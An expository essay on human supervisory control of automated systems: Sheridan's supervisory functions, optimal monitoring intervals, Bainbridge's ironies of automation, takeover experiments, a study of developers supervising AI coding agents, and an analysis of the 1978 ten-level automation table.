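Sheridan represented vague words such as "clean" as fuzzy sets, to which something can belong partly. A bare surface might belong fully to the set of clean surfaces, one with a thin film to a degree of 0.6, and one covered in barnacles not at all. The operator could then give rules such as "if the surface is fairly clean and the battery is low, start probing". The computer can work out from several rules what it would do in every situation and how strongly the rules support each response. It displays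 the results so that the operator can find the situations where support is weak and add more rules before the arm moves.

### Monitoring

Monitoring means watching the computer's work and making occasional small adjustments while automatic control continues. If the brush is leaving patches of weed, the operator might raise its force from 20 to 25 newtons. The computer sends pictures, measurements and warnings, and the operator has to know what normal progress looks like to judge them. A sudden drop in resistance against the brush could mean that it has cleared a thick patch or slipped off the weld.

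An operator may see a problem without understanding it. Sheridan cites Rouse's observation that people looking for a fault tend to seek evidence that confirms their guess and pay little attention to evidence against it. An operator who suspects a worn brush may study the bristles without checking whether the arm is pressing hard enough.

Trust also affects how closely people monitor. Sheridan and Hennessy argued that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems rather than how trustworthy it is. An operator who distrusts a sound routine may spend a long time checking it or do the job by hand, while one who trusts a poor routine may intervene too seldom. Sheridan and Hennessy expected novices to distrust a new system, but noted conflicting evidence from a 1982 thesis by Wood. Wood found that relatively inexperienced operators sometimes gave a task to a computer even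 though readily available evidence showed that they could do it faster and better themselves.

### Intervening

Intervening means interrupting automatic control to stop one task and start another, deal with an emergency by hand, or repair something. The operator orders a stop or takes over the controls, and the computer gives up control of the arm. The operator then needs to know what state the arm is in and how to do the work manually. Automation gives people less practice at manual work, and Sheridan and Hennessy listed maintaining manual skills as a research question.

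The operator also has to find out what went wrong. Sheridan borrows Jens Rasmussen's distinction between two kinds of search. In a topographic search, the operator checks the parts of the system for one that looks abnormal. In a symptomatic search, the operator goes through known patterns of symptoms until one matches. Suppose the force on the brush drops to zero. An operator searching topographically would examine the vehicle, the arm and the brush. One searching symptomatically might recall that when a brush head falls off, the force drops and the brush motor speeds up. A symptomatic search can be quicker, but only if the operator already knows the pattern. An operator who misdiagnoses the fault might press the bare spindle into the weld.

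Despite these risks, engineers had a reason to leave unusual situations to people. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy reported a common belief that human supervisors of complex plants handled such situations far better than computers did. Engineers could not fully describe the plant's behaviour in equations or specify exactly what a good result would be, especially when something unusual had happened.

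### Learning

Learning means using experience to plan better or to improve at the other functions. The computer can keep a history of the work, so the operator can ask what happened and when. The operator has to judge which lessons apply to the next job, since a force that cleaned one weld may be too low for another.

In a 1983 master's thesis that Sheridan summarises, Frank Laritz tested how well people could learn about a machine and pass their knowledge on to a computer. Five people experimented with a box containing a simple electrical circuit. They could set two inputs, read two outputs, and switch on any of four faults or none. They then wrote rules for recognising each fault, using words such as "high" and "low", and defined what each word meant.

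Laritz turned each person's rules into a program that chose the fault with the strongest support. One person's program was right in all 13 tests, and another's in only six. The tests included partial faults and pairs of faults, although the people had practised only with complete, single ones. For a pair, naming either fault counted as correct.

Laritz then tried a more complex circuit with eight possible faults, writing the rules himself. His program correctly identified every complete, single fault and the absence of any fault, but only 18 of 28 pairs and four of eight partial faults. Its performance on familiar faults was therefore a poor guide to its performance on others.

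Operators also need to learn when to trust their own judgement. Sheridan suggested asking them to predict whether each of their decisions would succeed, then comparing the predictions with the results. Suppose an operator reports 20 cracks and is right about 14. If they were confident about all 20, their confidence doesn't help them find the six errors. If they were confident about 13 of the correct reports and only one wrong one, they know fairly well which cracks to check again.

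### From one function back to another

The operator can correct some problems at the weld without a new plan. If patches of weed remain after the brush has finished, the operator can intervene and return to teaching by ordering another pass. But if the barnacles are too hard for the brush, the operator has to learn from the failure and make a new plan, perhaps using a water jet.

Sheridan and Hennessy assign minor faults to the loop through teaching and major faults to the loop through learning and planning. But a major fault can look like a series of minor ones. Suppose 12 metres of weld remain, and every metre needs a second pass of the brush, which takes six minutes. The extra passes will take 72 minutes. If fitting a water jet takes 20 minutes, and the jet cleans each metre as fast as a single pass of the brush, switching to the jet saves 52 minutes. An operator who deals with each dirty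 patch separately may never notice that switching would save time.

### How four roles became five

In 1978, Sheridan and his MIT colleagues gave the supervisor four roles: planning, ordering, monitoring and intervening. Learning was not a separate role. "Teaching" later replaced "ordering", which better describes how SUPERMAN's operators programmed the arm.

All five functions were in print by 1983, in a chapter on supervisory control in a report by the committee that later published Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop report. Sheridan and Hennessy credit them to a book chapter that Sheridan published in 1984, which is too late to be the first statement. Sheridan may have listed them earlier, in an MIT report of March 1982 on human-computer interaction in undersea systems or another of March 1983 on remote manipulators and vehicles.

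In March 1984, Sheridan listed six functions instead of five. His undated essay *Automation* lists a different six.

| Version | The supervisor's functions |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Planning, ordering, monitoring, intervening |
| 1983 | Planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening, learning |
| Sheridan, March 1984 | Planning, teaching, monitoring, discovering when the computer fails or completes its task, intervening, learning |
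| Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984 | Planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening, learning |
| Sheridan, undated | Planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening, learning |

The extra functions differ. Discovering a failure means noticing that the brush has stopped cleaning, and diagnosing it means working out that the brush head has fallen off. Someone who separated both from monitoring and intervening would count seven functions, so the number depends on how finely one divides the work.

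In *Automation*, Sheridan argued that no single model could cover all the functions. He compared this to modelling "management", which also involves many kinds of mental activity. Even with the list, he found it hard to say what the person's proper role was in each setting.

### Sharing and trading control

The 1978 account also described how the person and the computer can divide control. They share control when both work on the same task at once, and they trade control when one hands a task to the other. An intervention is a trade in which the computer gives control back to the person.

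A computer that shares control can extend the person's abilities or relieve the person of some of the work. A computer that receives control in a trade can back the person up, by standing ready to take over if the person fails, or replace the person altogether. Each of these could help with the weld:

| Control | What the computer does for the operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Extends | The operator guides the brush, and the computer cancels the vehicle's drift, so the operator can work more precisely than by hand alone |
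| Shared | Relieves | The operator steers the brush along the weld, and the computer keeps the force steady |
| Traded | Backs up | The operator controls the arm, and the computer takes over if the operator fails to stop it before a collision |
| Traded | Replaces | The computer brushes the whole weld |

The categories can overlap. A computer that keeps the brush's force steady relieves the operator of some work, and may also hold the force more evenly than any operator could. Backing up is an unusual kind of trade, because the person keeps control unless something goes wrong. Sheridan and his colleagues used the categories to think about which kinds of computer assistance to include in an experimental system, and had no mathematical theory behind them.

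The categories describe the possible arrangements but do not determine which one suits a task. If the designers followed Brooks and Sheridan's rule of automating only the predictable parts, the operator would find the weld under the weed and the computer would brush it. The right division of work between operator and computer can change during the job. If the brush uncovers a loose cable, the next metre is no longer predictable, and the operator may want to steer again.

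### Separate stages or overlapping activities?

The accounts differ on whether the five functions happen one after another. The 1983 list describes five roles that the operator has to divide their attention between. A year later, Sheridan and Hennessy turned them into a cycle of five steps. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a summary of a 2021 handbook chapter by Sheridan, describes them as usually successive steps, with the supervisor planning and learning off-line and monitoring while the machine is working.

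The order makes sense for a single instruction, because the operator cannot teach a plan that does not exist yet or monitor work that has not begun. Over a whole job, the functions overlap. An operator who raises the brush's force while monitoring is also doing a little teaching. Brushing four metres of weld takes 24 minutes, and the operator can use some of that time to plan the next inspection. If the weed comes off easily, the operator learns something useful before the first inspection has finished.

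Sheridan and Hennessy's table supports this reading. They considered which functions matter when a system is starting or stopping, running normally, malfunctioning, or out of operation for maintenance. They marked only monitoring as relevant in all four cases. It is therefore better to treat the five functions as kinds of work that have a natural order within one instruction than as separate periods of the supervisor's day.

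### Supervising AI coding agents

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, September 2026) tested the list by studying software developers who supervise AI coding agents, programs that can plan a change to software, run commands and edit files by themselves. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work for up to about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, using their usual agents and thinking aloud. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent.

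From these diagrams and observations, Park and colleagues replaced the five functions with seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. Planning now included the first round of teaching, because developers wrote plans in ordinary language that an agent could follow directly. While the agent worked, developers either monitored it or did something else ("wait"). "Teach" now meant correcting the agent after reviewing its finished work, though developers could also make the correction themselves ("manual fix"). "Update assets" replaced learning, because developers recorded lessons in files to guide the agent in later tasks. Laritz's participants had similarly turned their experience into rules for a computer.

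Before the developers drew their diagrams, the researchers showed them Sheridan's framework but told them not to feel bound by it. This may explain why planning, monitoring and teaching still appeared in the diagrams. The new stages are more convincing, because nothing in the framework prompted the developers to separate waiting from monitoring.

Park and colleagues then used their framework to analyse 102 Reddit discussion threads containing 12,912 comments. In an initial sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 relevant passages, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. These counts measure what developers wrote about, not how they spent their time. The researchers had used a language model to find threads with many passages that matched the seven stages, so the threads are a weak test of whether those stages are complete.

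The discussions show how work in one stage can reduce work in another. Developers had to keep agents on the intended task, check that working code was also well written, and keep understanding software they had not written. Some wrote more detailed plans so they could spend less time monitoring and correcting. Others turned repeated corrections into automatic checks, or had one agent review another's work. One developer ran separate reviews for security and data loss, gaps in the tests, and unnecessary complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice.

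## How often should a supervisor look, and how well do people take over?

A supervisor who does other work while a machine runs has to decide how often to check on it. Each check takes time, but the longer the supervisor waits, the less useful the last reading becomes. Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) gave a procedure for finding the best interval.

### The value of a fresh reading

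In Sheridan's model, the supervisor takes a reading of the process, resets the controls as well as the available information allows, and waits until the next reading. A value function gives a score to every combination of process state, control setting and interval. The supervisor has to choose the interval before knowing what the readings will be, so Sheridan used a Bayesian method known as preposterior analysis. It finds the best control setting for each possible reading, then averages the scores according to how likely each reading is. In symbols, the best interval T is the one that maximises:

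E(T) = Σᵣ p(r) maxᵤ Σₓ p(x | r, T) V(x, u, T)

Here p(r) is the probability of getting reading r, u is the control setting and V is the score. The term p(x | r, T) is the probability that the process is in state x at some moment during the wait, given the reading at the start.

As an illustration, suppose a submersible has to hold its position in a current that flows either north or south. The operator sets the thrusters to oppose it. The right setting earns 10 points a minute and the wrong one earns nothing. Each minute there is a 10% chance that the current reverses. The operator can therefore expect 10 points in the first minute after a look, 9 in the second, 8.2 in the third and 7.56 in the fourth. If each look costs 3 points, the averages per minute are:

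| Minutes between looks | Points earned | Cost of looking | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 9.50 | 1.50 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 9.07 | 1.00 | 8.07 |
| 4 | 8.69 | 0.75 | 7.94 |

The operator should look every three minutes. Without looking, the operator would have the right setting half the time and average 5 points a minute. A look adds 5 points in the first minute, 4 in the second, 3.2 in the third and so on, for a total that can never exceed 25. If the penalty for a look were more than 25 points, the operator would do better to set the thrusters once and leave them.

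### A simplified case

A simpler calculation, again with invented figures, shows what the best interval depends on. Suppose each look costs C, and the loss per minute grows at a steady rate a from the moment of the last look. Over an interval T the losses add up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of one look and dividing by T gives:

average cost = C/T + aT/2

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(2C/a).

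If each look takes up $8 of the operator's time, and the rate of loss rises by $1 a minute for every minute since the last look, the best interval is √16, or 4 minutes. The average cost is then $4 a minute. Looking every two minutes costs $5 a minute, and so does looking every eight. A supervisor who misjudges the interval by a factor of two pays only 25% more, so a rough estimate is usually good enough.

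The same formula works for occasional failures. Suppose a machine fails once in 100 minutes on average, and every minute before the operator notices costs $100. A failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the expected loss is again T/2 dollars a minute and the best interval is still four minutes. If engineers make the machine 100 times more reliable, the best interval rises to 40 minutes and the average cost falls from $4 a minute to 40 cents. But even when the operator looks at the best interval, each failure now goes unnoticed for 20 minutes on average instead of two, and costs $2,000 instead of $200.

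### How people depart from the best interval

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people's choices with the optimal strategy. Participants predicted a signal that varied randomly, but smoothly enough that a recent reading gave some indication of the next value. They worked at their own pace and chose how far ahead to predict before taking another sample. Their score combined the average penalty for sampling with the average squared error of their predictions.

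The participants departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways. For example, they were reluctant to choose long intervals, even when long intervals were best. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out the signal for which each person's behaviour would have been closest to optimal, and measured the departure by how much that signal differed from the real one.

Under the simplified formula, someone who looks every two minutes when every four would be best acts as if losses grew four times as fast as they do. The same interval would also suit someone who knows how fast losses grow but thinks a look costs $2 instead of $8. The interval alone does not show which mistake the person is making, so it does not show whether they need to learn more about the process or about what their time is worth for other work.

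Researchers can call a choice suboptimal only if they know the optimum. They know it in the laboratory, where they choose the signal and the scoring, but rarely for a real plant, because nobody can fully describe the process or define a good result. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded from the 1983 workshop that no single or simple model of supervisory control was yet appropriate. Each existing model described one function, such as monitoring or planning. Nobody had applied any of them to more than one of three kinds of work: starting and stopping a process, adjusting it, and dealing with faults.

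A decade of modelling had produced few predictions that designers could use. Sheridan and Hennessy explained why using Rasmussen's division of behaviour into three levels. Engineers could model practised skills, such as keeping a needle on a mark, and rules that link a known condition to a known action. But they could not model how someone reasons when weighing different strategies in an unfamiliar situation, as a supervisor often must in an emergency.

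Evidence from real emergencies was also slow to collect. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a study of nuclear plant failures in which investigators had only four major events to work with and needed nearly 120 hours to reconstruct the decisions in each, even with reasonably complete accident reports.

According to the workshop report, supervisors may act too seldom because the system has always done well, because they forget, or because they cannot cope and want to avoid responsibility. Others act too often because they distrust the system, do not understand what it will do if left alone, or like to be involved. Too many corrections can make a process unstable. Sheridan and Rouse's participants tended to look too often, but their signal changed constantly, so every look gave them new information, which is not true for someone watching a reliable plant.

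### Bainbridge's argument

Looking at the right moment helps little if the supervisor cannot then control the process. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself weakens this ability. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers who consider people unreliable try to automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they did not know how to automate, including the rare, difficult cases, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Operators used to stay ready for difficult cases by doing the easy work every day, but the computer now does that work.

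Manual skill is the first thing to suffer. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Judging the size and timing of an action takes practice, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. Such an operator has to wait for the result of each action, like someone controlling a remote arm through a delayed link. If the result looks odd, the operator may find it hard to tell whether the plant has a fault or the action was wrong. Takeovers usually happen after something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

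Operators also lose knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice could replace this experience. In many automated plants of the time, the people who monitored the computers had once run the process by hand, and some worried that the plants depended on skills that later operators would never acquire. If so, a plant's early record could overstate how safe it would be a generation later.

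Even an expert needs to know what the process is doing. Operators who run a plant by hand keep in mind the latest readings, what they have predicted and decided, and what they intend to do next. This knowledge takes time to build up, and some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once has no chance to do this.

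Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research to argue that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

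Supervision is also difficult when the computer makes complex decisions, because engineers install it to consider more factors than a person can, and to do so faster. The operator therefore cannot check every decision in real time, and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. If the operator disagrees with one, it is unclear whether the operator or the computer should prevail, since the engineers installed the computer to make better decisions than a person.

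Bainbridge drew these points from other people's research and from experience in industry, and did not test the whole argument in an experiment. The evidence for its steps is uneven. Studies that compare experienced operators with beginners show how much skill matters, but not how quickly it fades in someone who only monitors. Boredom and loss of status may matter too. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

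### Experiments with failing automation

Human factors researchers call people in this position "out of the loop." Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, applied the term to supervising, monitoring and other passive work, such as waiting for a critical event, deciding whether to step in, or accepting and rejecting a computer's actions. They proposed dividing the work so that the person keeps an active part in it.

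Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, separated control into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. Thirty people then worked on a complex simulated control task at various levels of automation, which assigned these functions to the person, the computer or both. The automation failed several times during the trials. The experimenters measured performance, workload and situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

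The effect of automation depended on which function the computer took over:

| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| Carrying out actions | Automating this improved performance most while everything worked, but people recovered less well after a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves |
| Selecting an option | Automating this reduced workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly |
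| Generating options | The person and computer did worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone |

The result for selection suggests that more automation does not always leave people less aware. A person who does not have to choose may have more attention left for watching. But better awareness does not guarantee better recovery, because a person must be able to carry out the work as well as understand the situation, and that is easier for someone who has been doing it all along. The failure of joint option generation is a reason not to assume that two contributors are better than one.

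*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about the failures, from a larger experiment in which 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them on when they left, and prevent any two from coming too close together. They all practised without automation for 30 minutes. Half then worked with lower-degree automation and half with higher-degree automation, for three 30-minute sessions.

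The lower automation coloured every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student still had to decide which were in conflict and order one aircraft to climb. The higher automation found the conflicts and gave the order itself. Both kinds of automation missed the same six of the 30 conflicts over the three sessions, and the students had to find those without help.

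Students with the lower automation resolved the missed conflicts faster. One likely reason is that they had more practice, since they had to deal with all 30 conflicts, while the automation resolved 24 of them for the other group. They also had to keep comparing flight paths, so they were already looking for conflicts when the colouring failed. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

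Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task. With either kind of automation, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, but more when their trust was higher than usual. Surprisingly, in an earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues with the higher automation, students responded more slowly after their trust had risen. Both results can be true, since responding more slowly is different from failing to resolve a conflict. On this evidence, a designer could not safely treat rising trust as a warning sign.

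Failures were also far more common than in most working systems. There were six in 90 minutes, or one every 15 minutes, which would keep many people alert. An operator whose system fails once a year has much more time to lose skill and attention, so the experiment may understate the difficulty. On the other hand, the students had only an hour of training and practice on the simulation, after a separate hour of judging whether pairs of aircraft would conflict. A professional controller would have years of manual experience.

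The pattern appears in more than one task. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that as automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Griffiths and colleagues note that some studies have found exceptions. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the existing data on human performance are suitable for design decisions in complex workplaces, where people have to do much more than spot pairs of converging aircraft.

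### Drivers who have to take over

Many drivers now have the same job without an operator's training. A car with conditional automation drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over on request. *When Context Dominates* (2026) summarises research in which drivers who did other things during automated driving were less aware of the situation and responded more slowly. Long periods of passive monitoring can also delay a driver's recognition of a hazard, so keeping the driver's eyes on the road is not enough.

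*Highly automated driving* compared drivers' mental abilities with how well they took over after a period of automation. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, was the best predictor of success. Hand-eye coordination and driving experience came next. Drivers who were better at suppressing an inappropriate response were less likely to crash. The importance of working memory fits Bainbridge's account of an operator who must quickly build a picture of the process, although the study covered only one kind of takeover.

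### Better displays and more time

Bainbridge thought any rare event that needs a quick response should have an alarm and, if necessary, a second alarm to report that the first has failed. But a panel full of flashing lights confuses people, so large plants also need a way to analyse the alarms and direct the operator to the right place.

Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank has a slowly growing leak, and the controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level constant. If the valve starts half open and has to open by another 5 percentage points every ten minutes, it will be fully open after 100 minutes, and only then will the level start to drop. An operator who watches only the level gets no warning before that, while one who can see the valve's usual range may notice the fault within half an hour. Bainbridge recommended that the automatic system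 monitor such unusual movements itself, and that it fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

If an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise the operator cannot trace a doubtful decision back to the step that caused it. Operators who rely on computer displays may also be lost if the computer fails. Bainbridge favoured a suggestion by Jervis and Pope to wire the main instruments directly and leave the quantitative detail to the computer.

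A display can't help much if the operator has no time to use it. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system can shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it first. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with a few thoroughly practised actions, then work out what has happened.

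*When Context Dominates* cites driving research in which alerts that adapted to the driver's mental state improved takeovers. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a system could similarly change its level of automation or reschedule work when an operator is at risk of performing badly. Their own mixed results show how hard it is to choose what should trigger such a change. Reducing automation to involve a tired operator can also backfire, because it gives that operator more to do.

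### Involvement and practice

Keeping people involved helps only if their part of the work is useful. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's. Artificial failures are also a poor way to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting the system. In the air traffic experiment, the students with lower automation did useful work, because they alone decided which aircraft to move.

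Operators can also keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short time during each shift. If that is impractical, they need a simulator. A crude one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. A picture of the control panel is enough to train them for some faults. If they have to recognise a fault from how readings change over time, the simulator has to reproduce those changes.

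No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies and giving operators practice in solving problems with the information they have. Written procedures cannot cover every case, and operators are employed to handle the cases they leave out, so it makes little sense to train them only to follow instructions. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience from ordinary work.

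Practising manual control can also slow the work, because the operator may do the job more slowly than the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted the organisation to settle this conflict between practice and efficiency with an explicit policy, and to follow that policy when assessing its operators. If it asks them to practise but judges them on efficiency, they will probably leave the controls to the computer.

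## What did the 1978 table say at each of its ten levels?

Operators stay practised only in the parts of a job they still do, so it matters exactly which parts the computer takes over. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce the 1978 table's descriptions of its ten levels almost in the original words:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything "up to the point of turning it over to the computer to implement" |
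| 2 | "Computer helps by determining the options" |
| 3 | "Computer helps to determine options and suggests one, which human need not follow" |
| 4 | "Computer selects an action, and human may or may not do it" |
| 5 | "Computer selects an action and implements it if human approves" |
| 6 | "Computer selects an action, informs human in plenty of time to stop it" |
| 7 | "Computer does the whole job and informs human what it did" |
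| 8 | As level seven, but the computer informs the person "only if human explicitly asks" |
| 9 | "Computer does the whole job and decides what the human should be told" |
| 10 | The computer does the whole job "if it decides it should be done", and informs the person if it decides that they should know |

These lines differ slightly from the original. At level eight, for example, the 1978 text has "tells" instead of "informs". The wording of level nine is less certain. In this version the computer decides what to tell the person, so the operator at least learns that something has happened. In the condensed list that most people now cite, the computer decides whether to tell them anything.

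### Three columns and a set of arrows

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes the original table as three pages long, with three columns. The first column described the interaction, the second listed what the person does, and the third listed what the computer does. Arrows between the second and third columns showed how each step depended on another.

The table's two columns of functions used six verbs: request, get, select, approve, start and tell. Kaber and Endsley list all of these except "request" in their summary of the table. Getting options, selecting an action and starting it are parts of the task, while requesting, approving and telling are how the person and the computer communicate about it.

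Johnson and colleagues redraw level six in detail. Suppose a vehicle with a mechanical arm is waiting beside a valve on a seabed pipeline when the pressure in the pipe drops. At level six, the decision about the valve would go like this:

1. The operator requests the options.
2. The computer gets them: leave the valve open, close it halfway or close it fully.
3. The operator asks the computer to select one.
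4. The computer selects full closure and informs the operator.
5. The operator approves.
6. The computer starts the arm.

Johnson and colleagues' drawing also has a seventh and an eighth step, in which the operator asks what the computer did and the computer tells them. They borrowed these steps from level eight to show all the functions in one picture. They thought this departed little from the original, because a footnote to the 1978 table mentioned other possible variations.

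The arrows contain information a plain list leaves out. If the designers removed the third step, the computer could go straight from finding the options to selecting one. Johnson and colleagues point out that the operator would then no longer see the options. The description "computer selects an action" would still be true, so someone with only the list could not tell the two designs apart.

The fifth step does not quite match the description of level six, which gives the operator time to stop the action, because neither column contains a "stop" function. Johnson and colleagues add that the operator would have to watch the computer while it works, although the arrows show the two taking turns. "Approve" presumably includes letting the time run out without objecting, because level six would be the same as level five if the computer had to wait for explicit approval.

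The description also gives no figure for "plenty of time", which depends on the link and the operator. Suppose the vehicle is 3 km away, so sound takes two seconds each way, and the operator needs 15 seconds to judge whether to close the valve. If the computer on the vehicle announces its choice and starts a 15-second timer, a veto could take 19 seconds to arrive, and the arm would already be turning the valve. If the computer on the ship runs the timer instead and sends the order only when it expires, 15 seconds is enough because the veto does not have to cross the link.

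### The valve at each level

The same valve decision can illustrate all ten levels. Johnson and colleagues give the functions for levels one and six. The other rows below are inferred from the level descriptions, so they may differ in detail from the original columns.

| Level | Finds the options | Selects one | Approves it | Starts the arm | Reports the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Operator | No separate step | Operator | Not mentioned |
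| 2 | Computer | Operator | No separate step | Operator | Not mentioned |
| 3 | Computer, perhaps with the operator | Operator, after a suggestion from the computer | No separate step | Operator | Not mentioned |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Operator | Operator | Not mentioned |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Operator | Computer | Not mentioned |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | Operator, who can also stay silent | Computer | Computer, before acting |
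| 7 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Computer, always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Computer, if the operator asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Nobody | Computer | Computer, as it decides |
| 10 | Computer | Computer, which also decides whether to act at all | Nobody | Computer | Computer, if it decides to |

At level one, the operator notices the drop in pressure, works out what the arm could do, and orders it to close the valve. At level two, the computer lists the three possible actions and the operator picks one. At level three, the computer also recommends closing the valve fully, but the operator can still order the arm to close it halfway.

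Level four leaves the operator less choice. The computer selects full closure of the valve, and the operator either carries it out or does not. An operator who would rather close the valve halfway apparently has to refuse and start the decision again.

Levels four and five differ only in who starts the arm. The operator gives the order at level four, while the computer gives it at level five once the operator approves. On a real control panel, the operator might press a single button in either case.

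The step from level five to level six changes what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy with another vehicle and misses the message, the valve stays open at level five, but the arm closes it at level six.

From level seven upwards, the computer acts without the operator's approval. At level seven, the operator learns afterwards that the arm has closed the valve. They can order the arm to open it again, but the oil has already stopped flowing. At level eight, an operator who doesn't ask may see the flow stop without knowing why. At level nine, asking may not help, because the computer controls what it reports.

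At level ten, the computer decides for itself whether anything needs doing. Johnson and colleagues infer that a person begins the activities in the table, because only the person can request options and only the computer can inform the person. This fits the first nine levels, since even at level nine the operator might have asked the computer to deal with the drop in pressure. At level ten the computer may still inform the operator, so the original is milder than the condensed list, in which the computer ignores the human.

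### Level one already includes a computer

People often describe level one as manual control. The condensed list contributes to this, since at its lowest level the computer offers no assistance and the person makes all decisions and takes all actions. Johnson and colleagues also call level one manual operation, in which people have to do everything.

The 1978 description is different because the person turns the job over to the computer "to implement". Johnson and colleagues have the person start the action at this level. The two descriptions are compatible if starting means giving the order and implementing means carrying it out. For example, the operator presses a button to close the valve, and the computer then works out how to move the joints, grips the handle and turns it.

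Other sources support this reading. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) prints the condensed list, but its text describes the computer as carrying out the decision at the lowest levels of the 1978 scale. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a page in an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, gives a later, eight-level version in which the person at level one does the whole task except for "actual operation by machine".

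"Manual" at level one therefore means that a person makes the decision, even if that person never guides the arm by hand. When an operator started Brooks's nut-removal program, for example, the decision to remove the nut was at level one, although the computer made all the movements that followed. An operator who worked a submersible's arm with switches had no computer to turn the job over to, and the table has no level zero for that arrangement.

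The difference affects comparisons with later tables. In the lowest of the ten levels that Kaber and Endsley tested, "Manual Control", the person also carries out the action. The lowest level of the 1978 table is closest to their third, "Batch Processing", in which a person chooses what to do and leaves the computer to carry it out.

The 1978 table cannot represent the improvement that Kaber and Endsley found when a computer helped carry out people's choices, because the computer already does this at the table's lowest level.

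### One decision at a time

The title of the original table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step". A level therefore describes one decision rather than a whole machine, which can be at several levels at once. While closing the valve, the system also has to decide which path the arm should take, how hard it should grip and when it should stop turning. The operator might order the closure at level one and approve the path at level five. The computer might choose the grip by itself and report the force only on request, which is level eight.

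The level also depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. Suppose the operator tells the computer to close the valve whenever the pressure falls below 50 bar. Choosing that rule is a decision at level one, because the operator thought of it and gave the order. If the pressure falls to 48 bar six hours later, and the computer closes the valve and then reports it, this second decision is at level seven. Calling the whole arrangement "manual" would overlook the second decision.

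Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about the driverless vehicles in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The organisers wanted vehicles that could find their own way round a course, but some could follow a road but not deal with traffic. Such a vehicle is only partly autonomous on the full course, but fully autonomous if its task is to follow an empty road. Johnson and colleagues argue that almost any machine becomes fully autonomous if its task is small enough.

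They also criticise researchers for applying the levels to everything a complex system does, when the levels described a single step. At level ten, the computer handled that step without a person, but the machine might still need people for other steps. Likewise, an operator at level one for the valve has kept one decision, which is much less than controlling the whole vehicle.

### What the table was for

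Johnson and colleagues read the levels as the design options that Sheridan and Verplank saw. The intermediate levels offered some of the benefits of a fully autonomous robot without the need to build one. The footnote about variations suits a list of options, which a designer can extend, better than a measuring scale, whose positions need to stay fixed.

The report's abstract is consistent with this. Sheridan and Verplank examined how a person's control of an undersea machine depends on the degree of automation, the way sensors and controls work together, and the demands of the task. Because automation was only one of these influences, its level alone could not predict how well the operator would do.

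The ten levels seem to be an aid to thought, like the categories of shared and traded control from the same year. Their descriptions don't measure how much work the computer does or how well.

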